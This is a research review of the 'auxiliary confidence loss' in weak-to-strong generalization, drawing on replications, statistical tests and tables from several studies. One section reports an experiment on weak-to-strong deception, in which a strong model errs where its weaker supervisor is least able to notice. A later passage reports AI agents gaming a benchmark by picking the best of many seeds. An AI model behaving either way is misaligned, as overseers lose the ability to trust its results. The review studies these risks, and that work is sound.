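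A loss that makes the student more confident also stretches the differences between its scores. Moving f from 0.6 to 0.9 widens the score difference from about 0.4 to 2.2 without changing which response wins. Pairwise accuracy would miss this stretching, but it could affect reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves. Burns and colleagues didn't study the reinforcement-learning step, and they list as an open problem whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up when a chatbot is trained against it.

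### Finetuning on the responses first

The conference paper suggests that reward modeling goes badly because pretrained models may not naturally represent the comparison between two responses. To make this comparison easier to draw out, the researchers first finetuned the student to generate the kind of text it would later judge. They trained it to predict the next word in all the conversations and responses in the comparison data, ignoring the human preferences. The responses included the ones that raters ranked worst, so in principle the student learned nothing from this step about which response was better.

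This generative finetuning raised the accuracy of both the weakly trained students and the ceiling model, which Burns and colleagues gave the same extra training before calculating PGR. PGR still improved by about 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the best point according to the true labels, PGR reached about 30 to 40 percent, which is competitive with the naive results on text and chess.

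The gain may be somewhat overstated because people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, and a student that learns to write like them may also learn some of what makes a response good. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest collecting responses only from weaker models in future work.

Generative finetuning changes what the student has learned before training on weak labels begins, while the confidence loss gives more weight to the student's own predictions during that training. If the confidence loss fails on preference data because the student's early predictions are poor, it might work better after generative finetuning. Burns and colleagues report results for generative finetuning combined with early stopping, but not with the confidence loss.

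### A small gain on open preference data

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) later applied the confidence loss to public preference data in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They used the four sizes of GPT-2, from about 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models had to pick the less harmful of two responses in CAI-Harmless, a dataset of short dialogues. The researchers trained on 4,000 weakly labeled pairs, tested on another 4,000 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

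The paper describes the benefit over ordinary cross-entropy as "modest" in one place and "slight" in another. It shows accuracies only in bar charts, and readers have to compare two separate charts to see the gain. It doesn't give a figure for the size of the gain or test whether the gain exceeds the variation between seeds.

The paper describes this as consistent with the 2023 findings, but it doesn't match them closely. GPT-2's largest and smallest versions differ by a factor of about 12 in parameters. In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss had no effect or did slight harm on text at gaps that small, so those results would lead us to expect no gain. The new result also differs from the one-line report on ChatGPT data. That difference could be due to chance, or to the data, because harmlessness alone may be easier for a pretrained model to recognize than the mixture of qualities that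 ChatGPT's raters judged.

Yao and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the loss, with a mixing weight of 0.2. At that weight, a student can overturn only weak labels between 0.375 and 0.625. They describe the weight as constant and mention no warm-up. They chose a low value to limit the instability that the loss introduces within a batch, because their batches held only 16 pairs.

That instability may come from the threshold. The paper writes every pair with the preferred response first, so the correct class is always 1. If the training code kept that order and split each batch in half, as in 2023, it would label the rejected response as preferred in half of the pairs, however good the student was. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would avoid the problem, but the paper doesn't say which rule it used. If the code did split the batches, a better threshold might have produced a larger gain.

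### Reversing the loss

The confidence loss was a side experiment for Yao and colleagues. Their main proposal is to swap the roles of student and supervisor in the loss. With f for the student's probability and w for the weak label, reverse cross-entropy is

CE(w, f) = −f · log w − (1 − f) · log(1 − w)

They also tested reverse KL divergence, which subtracts the student's own entropy from this and is smallest when f equals w. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The ordinary, or forward, version trains the student in the same way as ordinary cross-entropy.

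The table compares how strongly each loss pulls the student's score towards the supervisor's side when the weak label is 0.3 and the student favors the opposite answer. The values are derivatives calculated from the formulas, with the hardened prediction set to 1 in the confidence term.

| Loss | Pull when the student is at 0.6 | Pull when the student is at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.65 |
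| Confidence loss, α = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reverse cross-entropy with confidence term, α = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Ordinary cross-entropy has its largest gradient when the student confidently disagrees with the supervisor. Reverse cross-entropy has almost no gradient there, so it gives some of the protection that the confidence loss was meant to provide, without a threshold or a mixing weight. However, its gradient never reaches zero while the student is undecided, so an undecided student moves towards complete certainty in the supervisor's answer, even when the supervisor gave that answer a probability of only 70 percent. The authors warn that reverse losses may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

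With GPT-2, reverse KL divergence beat forward KL divergence in all 12 comparisons on CAI-Harmless and a dataset of helpful responses, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With Pythia, another open model family, the reverse losses were ahead in only 7 of 12. The paper suggests that Pythia supervisors make fewer errors, which leaves less for the reverse losses to correct.

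With the confidence term added to both forward and reverse cross-entropy, the reverse version consistently did better. This comparison used only GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, so it doesn't show whether the confidence loss itself would help with Pythia models or on the helpfulness data.

### When the student leans the wrong way

Another experiment on CAI-Harmless shows what can happen when training reinforces a student's mistakes. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, were studying what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a strong model behaves well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and badly where it isn't. They trained reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families on weak labels for harmlessness, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. In one condition they added a conflicting goal. Here f is the probability that the student gives to the harmless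 response:

L = CE(f, w) + 0.5 · CE(f, 0), with the second term active only when f is below 0.5

Whenever the student leans towards the harmful response, the extra term rewards it for leaning further. Unlike the confidence term from the 2023 loss, this term reinforces the student's own answer only when that answer is wrong. Dividing the whole expression by 1.5 gives the blended target of the confidence loss with a mixing weight of one third. By the earlier arithmetic, the loss then keeps the student leaning towards the harmful response unless the supervisor gives the harmless one a probability above 0.75.

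Yang and colleagues counted the test pairs that this student got wrong and that a student trained only for harmlessness got right. They then counted how many of these new mistakes were on pairs where the supervisor was unsure but the strong model, when trained on true labels, was confident. Almost all their experiments had some mistakes of this kind, and their share of the new mistakes grew with the capability gap between supervisor and student.

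The authors read this as a safety problem, because a supervisor is least likely to notice mistakes in areas it doesn't understand. The pattern doesn't require intent to deceive. Their main analysis counts a supervisor as unsure when its confidence is at most 0.75. Those are the labels the extra term allows the student to overturn, so some concentration of mistakes there follows from the formula, though they report similar patterns with other cutoffs.

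The real confidence loss also reinforces correct answers, so this experiment doesn't show that it would do harm. It does illustrate a risk, because at a low mixing weight the loss gives the student the most freedom on the examples where the supervisor is least certain. A student with good judgment would use that freedom to correct weak labels, but if training has also given the student a bias, the freedom protects that bias where the supervisor is least able to correct it.

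### Text generation

The chess task is a small case of text generation, since each answer is a few characters long. Longer text poses more difficulties, and Burns and colleagues list complicated generative tasks as future work. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from tens of thousands. The natural extension of the confidence loss would compare student and supervisor at every token and treat the student's most likely token as its hardened prediction.

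The mixing weight would then behave differently, and a setting that is cautious for classification could let the student overrule its supervisor on many ordinary word choices. With more than two options, the student's choice wins when the supervisor's probability for its own favorite exceeds its probability for the student's favorite by less than α / (1 − α). At α = 0.2 this limit is 0.25, which agrees with the two-class rule. In a yes/no task, a supervisor that is fairly sure easily has a lead above the limit. In running text, a supervisor might give "large" a probability of 0.3 and "big" 0.1, because several words would do. That lead is only 0.2, so a student that prefers "big" would overturn the label.

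Most of those disagreements wouldn't matter, because they would be between acceptable alternatives such as "large" and "big". Reinforcing the student's most probable word each time would mostly make its writing less varied. The disagreements that matter, such as those over a wrong step in an argument, may involve only a few tokens among hundreds.

Another problem is that, during training, the student usually predicts each token from the supervisor's preceding text. If the supervisor makes a mistake in the first sentence, the student's later predictions continue from that mistake. Training the student toward its own prediction of the next token doesn't help it start the answer differently. A version of the loss that compared whole answers would avoid this, but the student would have to write its own answer to each question during training, and there would have to be a way to judge whether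 two differently worded answers agree.

Burns and colleagues think that their product loss, which multiplies the two models' probabilities, might adapt to text generation. If the student gives "big" a probability of 0.5 and "large" 0.1, while the supervisor gives them 0.1 and 0.3, the products are 0.05 and 0.03. The target then favors "big", the student's more likely word, but only because the supervisor also gives it some probability. A word with almost no probability from the supervisor would stay unlikely even if the student gave it a high one. That would limit the harm from a bad student, but it would also stop a good one from overriding a confident supervisor.

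## Replications with open models and the effect of the random seed

In one of the broadest tests of the confidence loss on open models, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the gain was not clearly distinguishable from chance in two standard statistical tests. OpenAI has published code for running weak-to-strong experiments on open models, with plots for five datasets.

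### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used the 22 datasets from the 2023 paper, with SciQ in two versions (with and without the supporting passage), and added two more, for a total of 25. It discarded OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them (an AUC above 0.999). Such scores are odd for OpenBookQA because a model this small shouldn't separate right answers to elementary science questions from wrong ones almost without error. The way the items were written may have given the answers away. A milder version of the same fault could affect some of the other 21 datasets, though the post doesn't discuss this.

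All models trained for three epochs with low-rank finetuning (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here of rank 8. As in OpenAI's 2023 experiments, early stopping relied on the weak labels. LoRA limits how far a student can move from its pretrained state, so the student may copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, leaving fewer for the confidence loss to prevent. However, LoRA alone didn't beat naive finetuning in OpenAI's tests.

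The mixing weight was 0.5, and the post mentions no warm-up. If there was none, the loss favored the student's answer over every contradicting label before the student had learned the task, which would have put the method at a disadvantage.

EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, so its clearest positive result, a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0 on all 21 datasets, describes students trained with that loss. Only a separate comparison of loss functions, also scored by AUC, shows what the loss added. Making a student more confident in every answer it already gives wouldn't change its AUC, so any difference between the losses must come from how the students rank the examples.

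### Sixteen wins out of 21

EleutherAI compared a student trained with the confidence loss to one trained with plain cross-entropy on each of 21 datasets, then ran two statistical tests on the differences. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable to the confidence loss if the loss had no effect.

The paired t-test asks whether the mean difference is large compared with the spread of the differences:

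t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √21)

The reported p-value of .135 corresponds to a t of about 1.14, which implies that the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation between datasets. If that ratio held, it would take about 46 datasets to bring the p-value down to .05.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size, from smallest (1) to largest (21), and checks whether the ranks of the wins add up to more than expected by chance. One extreme dataset affects this test less than it affects the t-test. The p-value was .079.

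A sign test counts wins and ignores their size. If each loss function were equally likely to win on any dataset, the binomial probability of 16 or more wins out of 21 would be 27,896 / 2,097,152, or about .013. This calculation assumes that the datasets are independent. EleutherAI didn't report this test.

| Test | What it uses | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The size of each difference | .135 | .27 |
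| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The rank of each difference by size | .079 | .16 |
| Sign test | Only which loss won | .013 | .027 |

The one-sided figures count harm from the loss the same as no effect. Since the loss slightly harmed smaller students in 2023, the two-sided figures are more cautious.

The three tests disagree because the wins were mostly small and the losses larger. We can infer this from the Wilcoxon result without the individual scores. The ranks of the differences, from 1 to 21, add up to 231, and a p-value of .079 means that the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse account for about 75 of that total, assuming no ties. Their average rank is therefore about 15, compared with 11 for differences of typical size.

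An invented example with 21 datasets shows how this works. The differences have sizes 1 to 20, plus one of 33, in arbitrary units. The confidence loss does worse on the datasets with differences of 8, 12, 15, 18 and 33, and better on the other 16. These numbers give almost exactly the three one-sided p-values above. The median change is a gain of 6, but the mean gain is only 3.4. Without the dataset with the difference of 33, the t-test's p-value would fall from .135 to about .025, so a single unlucky training run could decide whether the average gain looks real.

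If a developer wants to know the chance that the loss helps on one new task of this kind, the best estimate is 16 in 21, or 76 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 53 to 92 percent. For the average gain over many tasks, the relevant test is the t-test, which does not rule out an average of zero.

The datasets aren't fully independent either, because the two versions of SciQ contain the same questions. If the loss did better on both and they count as one dataset, it did better on 15 of 20 datasets, and the sign test gives a p-value of about .021. All 21 comparisons also use the same pair of pretrained models, so none of the tests shows whether another pair would give the same result.

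### Where the two models fall on the 2023 curves

EleutherAI didn't expect the confidence loss to have a large effect at this scale. The 2023 curves measure a model's size by its pretraining compute as a share of GPT-4's, and EleutherAI estimated that its two models fall in a region where the loss made little difference. It assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute is proportional to parameters times training text. It also assumed that the amount of text is proportional to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B has 1/250 as many parameters as the assumed GPT-4, so its estimated compute is 1/62,500 of GPT-4's.

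The guess about GPT-4's size is a less serious weakness than the rule about text. If GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion, both models' shares would rise fourfold and the ratio between them wouldn't change. EleutherAI's rule implies that Llama 3 8B saw 1/250 as much text as GPT-4, but a developer who wants a good small model has strong reasons to train it on more than that. The table compares this rule with the assumption that all three models saw the same amount of text.

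| Assumption about training text | Qwen1.5 0.5B, share of GPT-4's compute | Llama 3 8B, share of GPT-4's compute | Ratio of student to supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to parameters | 1/16,000,000 | 1/62,500 | 256 |
| The same for all models | 1/4,000 | 1/250 | 16 |

The student's position on the 2023 scale therefore varies by a factor of 250, more than two of the seven orders of magnitude that the curves span. Under the first assumption the student is very small by 2023 standards, and under the second the gap between supervisor and student is narrow. The 2023 experiment found little benefit in either situation, so EleutherAI's explanation is more reliable than its conversion.

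Compute is also only a proxy for ability. The 2023 models shared an architecture and pretraining data, so more compute generally meant a better model. Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 come from different developers with different data and methods, so the same compute may have produced different levels of ability. A more direct check would be to sort the 21 datasets by the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling and see whether the wins occur where the gap is widest. The post does not include this analysis.

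### Other ways of favoring the student

EleutherAI tried two more loss functions. The entropy loss uses the student's raw probability in place of the hardened prediction:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · H(f)

Here H(f) is the entropy of the student's prediction, with the sign that the entropy term in the 2023 paper should have had.

At a mixing weight of 0.5, the entropy term is too weak to overturn a label. If f is the student's probability and w is the weak label, the entropy term pulls the student's score with a strength of f(1 − f) · log(f / (1 − f)), which never exceeds 0.22, while the weak label pulls the other way with a strength of f − w. When the student is above 0.5 and the weak label is below 0.5, the label's pull is always stronger, so the student moves towards the supervisor's answer. When both are on the same side of 0.5, the loss exaggerates the label, whether or not it is correct.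 With a weak label of 0.7, the student settles at about 0.9.

The other, the confidence-window loss, is cross-entropy applied only to examples on which the student is unsure. It skips an example when the student's probability is further from 0.5 than a threshold, which EleutherAI set to the median confidence of the weak labels. If the weak labels' median distance from 0.5 is 0.2, training uses only examples where the student's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Weak labels therefore don't override the student's confident answers, but they also can't correct its confident mistakes.

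EleutherAI did not find either of these changes or the confidence loss "convincingly better than cross-entropy", but it considered the confidence loss the most promising change it tried.

Its other experiments also gave the student more influence over its own training. In strong-to-strong training, the trained student relabeled its training data, and a fresh copy of the same model then trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the weak labels from the pretrained student's activations. They used the probes either to drop the 10 percent of examples where probe and label disagreed most or to replace all the labels. Both methods did poorly on many datasets and only occasionally beat ordinary weak-to-strong training.

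EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why several methods with the same aim had so little effect, but it can't fully explain the result on a dataset where the confidence loss did clear harm. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models, and it argues that anyone using weak supervision needs a check more reliable than the supervisor. For the confidence loss, this means that a developer without some true labels can't tell whether a new task resembles the 16 datasets or the other five.

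### OpenAI's released code

Burns and colleagues released a reimplementation of the text-classification experiment that runs on open models. They describe it as not well tested, but say that it "gives qualitatively similar results when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A single run with two models of similar size meets neither condition, so finding no effect in such a run does not contradict their report.

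The plotting notebook covers the four GPT-2 sizes and Qwen models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model has a little over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, which means more than 10,000 times the compute by EleutherAI's rule. This gap is wider than EleutherAI's but about 1,000 times smaller than the widest in 2023.

The repository includes plots for SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, which papers from 2025 also used to test the loss. It also has plots for Amazon Polarity, where the task is to judge whether a product review is positive, and Anthropic HH, which contains human preferences between chatbot responses. The notebook plots accuracy curves for each supervisor and each loss, and tabulates each loss's median PGR. That median is a poor guide to when the confidence loss helps. It pools all 21 pairs of different-sized models that can be made from the seven models, from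 neighboring GPT-2 models to the pair with the widest gap, so a benefit at wide gaps and harm at narrow ones could cancel out.

Anthropic HH needs particular care because the model sees only one conversation and must predict whether its final response was the one people preferred. It can't compare two responses, as in reward modeling. A mediocre response may have won against a terrible one, and a good response may have lost to an excellent one, so even a very capable model would often be wrong. If the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, PGR for this dataset is mostly noise.

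Users of the code have also raised doubts. *GitHub / openai/weak-to-strong issues and pull requests*, an undated list of the repository's threads on Ecosyste.ms, includes an open proposal titled "Fix confidence loss to scale up correctly". That title is consistent with the sudden jump in the mixing weight at the end of the released warm-up. In two other open threads, users question the Anthropic HH results and ask about accuracy well below the reported level. The titles alone don't establish a cause, but they are a reason not to treat the code's output as a clean test of the method.

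Small runs make the warm-up flaw worse. In Burns and colleagues' code, the student's classification head starts at zero, unlike the 2023 head, so the student at first gives every example a probability of exactly 0.5. At the default settings, the warm-up lasts about 2,000 examples on a large enough dataset. The documentation's example command for the confidence loss uses only 1,000 documents, half of which get weak labels. That run lasts 31 steps, and the mixing weight jumps to 0.5 after four steps, when the student has seen only 128 examples.

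### How far one seed can move a result

The seed affects less in this code than in many training setups. Burns and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, to make runs repeatable, and the new head starts at zero rather than at random values. The seed determines the order of the examples and which half of the data trains the supervisor. On the multiple-choice datasets, it also determines whether each question appears with a right or a wrong answer, including in the test set. Runs that use the same seed and differ only in the loss share the same data and weak labels, so the fairest comparison is between losses within a seed. According to a comment in the older notebook, results can differ slightly even between machines.

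The size of the test set limits how small the noise can be. The table gives the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, in percentage points. The last column is for two students of similar accuracy that answer the same questions and disagree on 10 percent of them. The figures are calculated and leave out variation from training.

| Test questions | Where the code uses this number | One student at 75 percent accuracy | Difference between two students |
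|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Example command | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 200 | Default in the original script | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | Default in the newer script | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the supervisor and ceiling are ten points apart, an error of 2.2 points in the accuracy difference between the two losses changes the difference in PGR by 0.22. In a single run of the original script with default settings, the confidence loss could easily gain or lose that much by chance. Under the newer default, a dataset with fewer than 10,000 test questions uses all of them, so its noise lies between the last two rows.

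Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that seeds matter in practice. They used models similar to EleutherAI's, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. Most of their baselines, which don't include the confidence loss, had a PGR of about 0.2. Their AI agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation of models. This works only if scores differ noticeably between seeds. The researchers count it as cheating and don't report how much it raised the score.

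If PGR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten seeds will on average score about 0.15 above the mean. Someone who compared the best of ten seeds for a new method with a single seed for the baseline could report that much improvement from a method that does nothing. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the best configuration gained half a point, which they judged to be within the noise.

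None of this work measures how much results with the confidence loss vary between seeds. EleutherAI's post doesn't give the number of seeds. OpenAI's documentation recommends using several, but its text gives no spread. Yao and colleagues ran three seeds on preference data and don't give a spread either. This makes the 16 wins harder to interpret, because the spread across EleutherAI's datasets mixes real differences between tasks with chance differences between runs.

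Repeated runs would show how much of the spread in the results comes from the seeds and how much from real differences between tasks. Suppose each of the 21 comparisons were an average over five seeds and the mean gain stayed the same. The t-test's p-value would fall from .135 to about .01 if the seeds caused all of the spread, and to about .08 if they accounted for half of the variance. If they accounted for none of it, the p-value would stay at .135, and the loss would really do harm on the five datasets where it did worse.

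## Later text-classification papers that use the loss as a baseline

Most later results on the confidence loss come from papers that propose a different method and include the loss as a baseline. The fullest set is in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li, who trained one student with each of two supervisors on three datasets. The loss raised accuracy in four of the six cases and made no difference in one. In the sixth, it left the student less accurate than its supervisor. That case had the wider of the two capability gaps, where the 2023 results suggest the loss should help most.

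### One student, two supervisors

The student was Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The two supervisors were the smallest GPT-2, with about a hundredth as many parameters, and Qwen-1.8B, with about an eighth. The datasets were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about a short text). Lang, Huang and Li drew up to 20,000 examples from each dataset and split them between supervisor and student as in 2023. They trained all models for two epochs, using OpenAI's released code with its default settings.

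The table gives accuracy and performance gap recovered (PGR), both in percent.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Naive student | Student with confidence loss | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 | 46.0 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 | 3.9 | −10.8 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
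| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 44.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 | 17.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 20.9 |

The negative value for BoolQ follows directly from the unrounded accuracies:

(62.22 − 64.91) / (89.91 − 64.91) = −2.69 / 25.00 = −0.108

On SciQ, the loss raised PGR by about 15 points under both supervisors. That added 4.3 points of accuracy under GPT-2, where the supervisor and ceiling are 28.7 points apart, but only 1.4 under Qwen-1.8B, where the gap is 9.6 points. On SciQ's 1,000 test questions, those gains amount to 43 and 14 more right answers. If the naive student and the student trained with the loss disagree on 100 questions, chance alone typically shifts the difference between them by about 10 answers, so it could explain the gain of 14 but is unlikely to explain the gain of 43.

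### The reversal on BoolQ

Only CosmosQA follows the 2023 pattern, with the loss raising PGR by 6 points at the wide gap and not at all at the narrow one. On SciQ, the loss raised PGR equally at both gaps. BoolQ reverses the pattern, as the loss lowered PGR by about 15 points under the much weaker supervisor and raised it by about 15 under the stronger one.

The median PGR, the summary statistic from 2023, would have hidden this. Over the three datasets it rises from 21 to 27 percent under GPT-2 and from 21 to 33 percent under Qwen-1.8B, so the medians alone would suggest that the loss helped with both supervisors.

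On BoolQ, the student trained with the loss scored 3.7 points below the naive student, which is probably too large a drop to be due to chance in which questions were in the test set. Even if the two students gave different answers to one question in five, a test set of 600 questions would be enough to make the 3.7-point drop two standard errors.

Other rows of the same table support this. Lang, Huang and Li also tried the product loss from the 2023 paper and an adaptive relative of the confidence loss, which adjusts the balance between weak label and student for each example. Both build the student's own predictions into its training target, and students trained with them reached 61.0 and 62.8 percent, below the supervisor's 64.9. Reverse KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) are smallest when the student matches the weak label, and students trained with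 them reached 66.3 and 65.8 percent, close to the naive student's 65.9. Only the three losses that gave weight to the student's own answers did harm. The five runs share one set of weak labels, though, so a different GPT-2 supervisor might have changed all five results.

The cause could be a drift towards answering "yes". About 62 percent of the answers in the original BoolQ are "yes", and the authors describe balancing the classes only for multiple-choice datasets. If they left BoolQ as it was, a student that always answered "yes" would score about 62 percent, and the three failed students scored between 61.0 and 62.8. The released code would not prevent this drift if the supervisor also answered "yes" too often, since its threshold follows the supervisor's labels. The paper doesn't report each student's share of "yes" answers, which would settle the question.

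### Does the loss amplify what the student has learned?

The loss may amplify whatever the student has learned by the end of the warm-up. This would explain both the gains and the reversal, since the loss should then help a student that already does better than its supervisor and harm one that has learned little.

A direct test would need the student's accuracy at the end of the warm-up, which the paper doesn't give. The best available substitute is the naive student's final lead over its supervisor, which equals the share of questions only the student gets right minus the share only the supervisor gets right. On BoolQ under GPT-2, the lead is one point. If the two disagree on 20 of 100 questions, the student is right on about 10.5 of those and the supervisor on 9.5, so the student is right barely more than half the time when they disagree. On SciQ under GPT-2, the lead is 13.2 points. If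 they disagree on 30 of 100 questions, the student is right on about 21.6 of them.

The table sorts the six cases by this lead. Both columns are in points of accuracy.

| Case | Naive student's lead over its supervisor | Change from the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 13.2 | +4.3 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 4.8 | +1.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 4.3 | +1.4 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 2.2 | 0.0 |
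| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 1.9 | +1.7 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 1.0 | −3.7 |

The student gained most where its lead was largest, and the only real loss came where its lead was smallest. BoolQ under Qwen-1.8B is an exception, since the student had a small lead and still gained. The rank correlation between lead and gain is 0.6, where 1 would mean that both have the same order. Shuffling six numbers at random gives a correlation at least that high about 12 percent of the time.

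The exception may come from a naive finetuning run that happened to score low. On BoolQ under Qwen-1.8B, all five alternative losses beat naive finetuning, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which don't use the student's answers as a target, gained slightly more than the confidence loss did. If the baseline was low by chance, the student's true lead was larger and the gain from the loss smaller. The pattern would be almost perfect without this case, but dropping it after seeing the results would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

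The paper's own method provides some further support. It relies on a classifier that predicts whether the student knows the answer to a question. With training data from the same dataset, the classifier's AUC for separating known from unknown answers was 0.92 on SciQ, 0.88 on CosmosQA and 0.85 on BoolQ. The datasets fall in the same order when ranked by the effect of the confidence loss under GPT-2, so the student may find it hardest to tell what it knows on BoolQ, where relying on its own predictions did harm. With only three datasets, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

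The amplification explanation is plausible and agrees with the 2023 finding that the loss hurts where larger models do worse, but these six cases can't distinguish it from an explanation based on the type of task. All six use the same student, and SciQ and BoolQ differ in many ways besides how much the student learned. For example, BoolQ questions come with a passage.

### Signs of single runs

Lang, Huang and Li describe their method as significantly better than the baselines but report no seeds, error bars or significance tests. Their SciQ accuracies suggest that each result in the two main tables comes from a single run. On a test set of 1,000 questions, the accuracy of one run is always a multiple of 0.1%, but the mean of three runs is a multiple of 0.1% only about a third of the time. All 17 different SciQ accuracies in those tables are multiples of 0.1%. A separate table of variants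 of their method includes SciQ accuracies of 89.86 and 90.23, which one run couldn't produce, so they may have repeated some experiments.

The changes of 1.4 to 1.7 points in three of the cases could easily shrink or disappear in a second run with a different seed. The gain of 4.3 points on SciQ and the fall of 3.7 points on BoolQ are more likely to replicate.

### What a baseline row can show

The paper's own method also lets the student overrule its supervisor, but it uses a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer. The classifier is trained on true labels from ARC, another set of science questions. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own label. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar examples in the batch.

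This method beat the confidence loss in all six cases, by 0.9 to 6.4 points, but it also had true labels from another dataset, which the confidence loss does not use. One variant trained on the same ARC labels but did not use the classifier to choose between labels. Under Qwen-1.8B, it scored 90.0 percent on SciQ, 82.6 on BoolQ and 82.3 on CosmosQA, against 89.5, 82.5 and 81.3 for the confidence loss. Extra training on true labels from a related task was therefore enough to match or beat the loss, even without the classifier.

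The comparison between the confidence loss and naive finetuning is less open to this objection, because both are baselines and the researchers had no stake in which did better. But they also had little reason to investigate when one did badly. A researcher who set out to test the loss would probably have responded to a negative PGR on BoolQ by trying a lower mixing weight, a longer warm-up or a different threshold.

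Lang, Huang and Li instead describe a fixed mixing weight, usually 0.5, and default settings, which include the released code's abrupt end to the warm-up after a tenth of training. On SciQ, which has about 5,800 weakly labeled examples, that tenth is about 36 batches, or 1,170 examples. If a student has learned almost nothing from a GPT-2 supervisor by then, its own answers take over anyway. The BoolQ result is good evidence that the loss can fail badly at one common setting, but much weaker evidence about whether a better setting exists for that pair of models.

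### Fifteen comparisons with tuned settings

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues tested the auxiliary confidence loss under more favorable conditions. They tried six versions, combining a maximum mixing weight of 0.5 or 0.75 with a warm-up over the first 20, 50 or 100 percent of training, and reported the best result. Their text datasets for this comparison were Amazon Polarity and two sets of preferences between chatbot responses, CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF. They used SciQ and Twitter Sentiment only in experiments with other losses.

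The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from ordinary cross-entropy to the best version of the confidence loss.

| Supervisor and student | Amazon Polarity | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium | no result | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-2, GPT-2 Large | no result | +0.63 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | no result | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | +0.30 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
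| Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | +0.60 | −0.38 | +1.70 |
| Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | +0.50 | −0.35 | +1.30 |

The loss came out ahead in 10 of 15 comparisons, but most of the differences are tiny, and reporting the best of its six versions favors it over ordinary cross-entropy, which had no such choice of settings. If all six were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would score about 0.4 points above the average. The gains on Amazon Polarity, 0.3 to 0.6 points, could arise this way, and on a test set of 1,000 reviews they amount to three to six more right answers. The paper divides each dataset into parts for training the supervisor, training the student and testing, and mentions no validation set, so the best version was apparently chosen by its test accuracy.

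The same bias makes the results on CAI-Harmless more informative. Even with the best of its six versions, the loss did worse than ordinary cross-entropy in five of six comparisons, although never by more than 0.4 points. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy already scored between 93 and 96.5 percent, which left little room for improvement. The loss helped only when the smallest GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 Large, the widest gap among the GPT-2 pairs. That partly agrees with the small benefit Yao and colleagues found on the same dataset in their earlier work with GPT-2.

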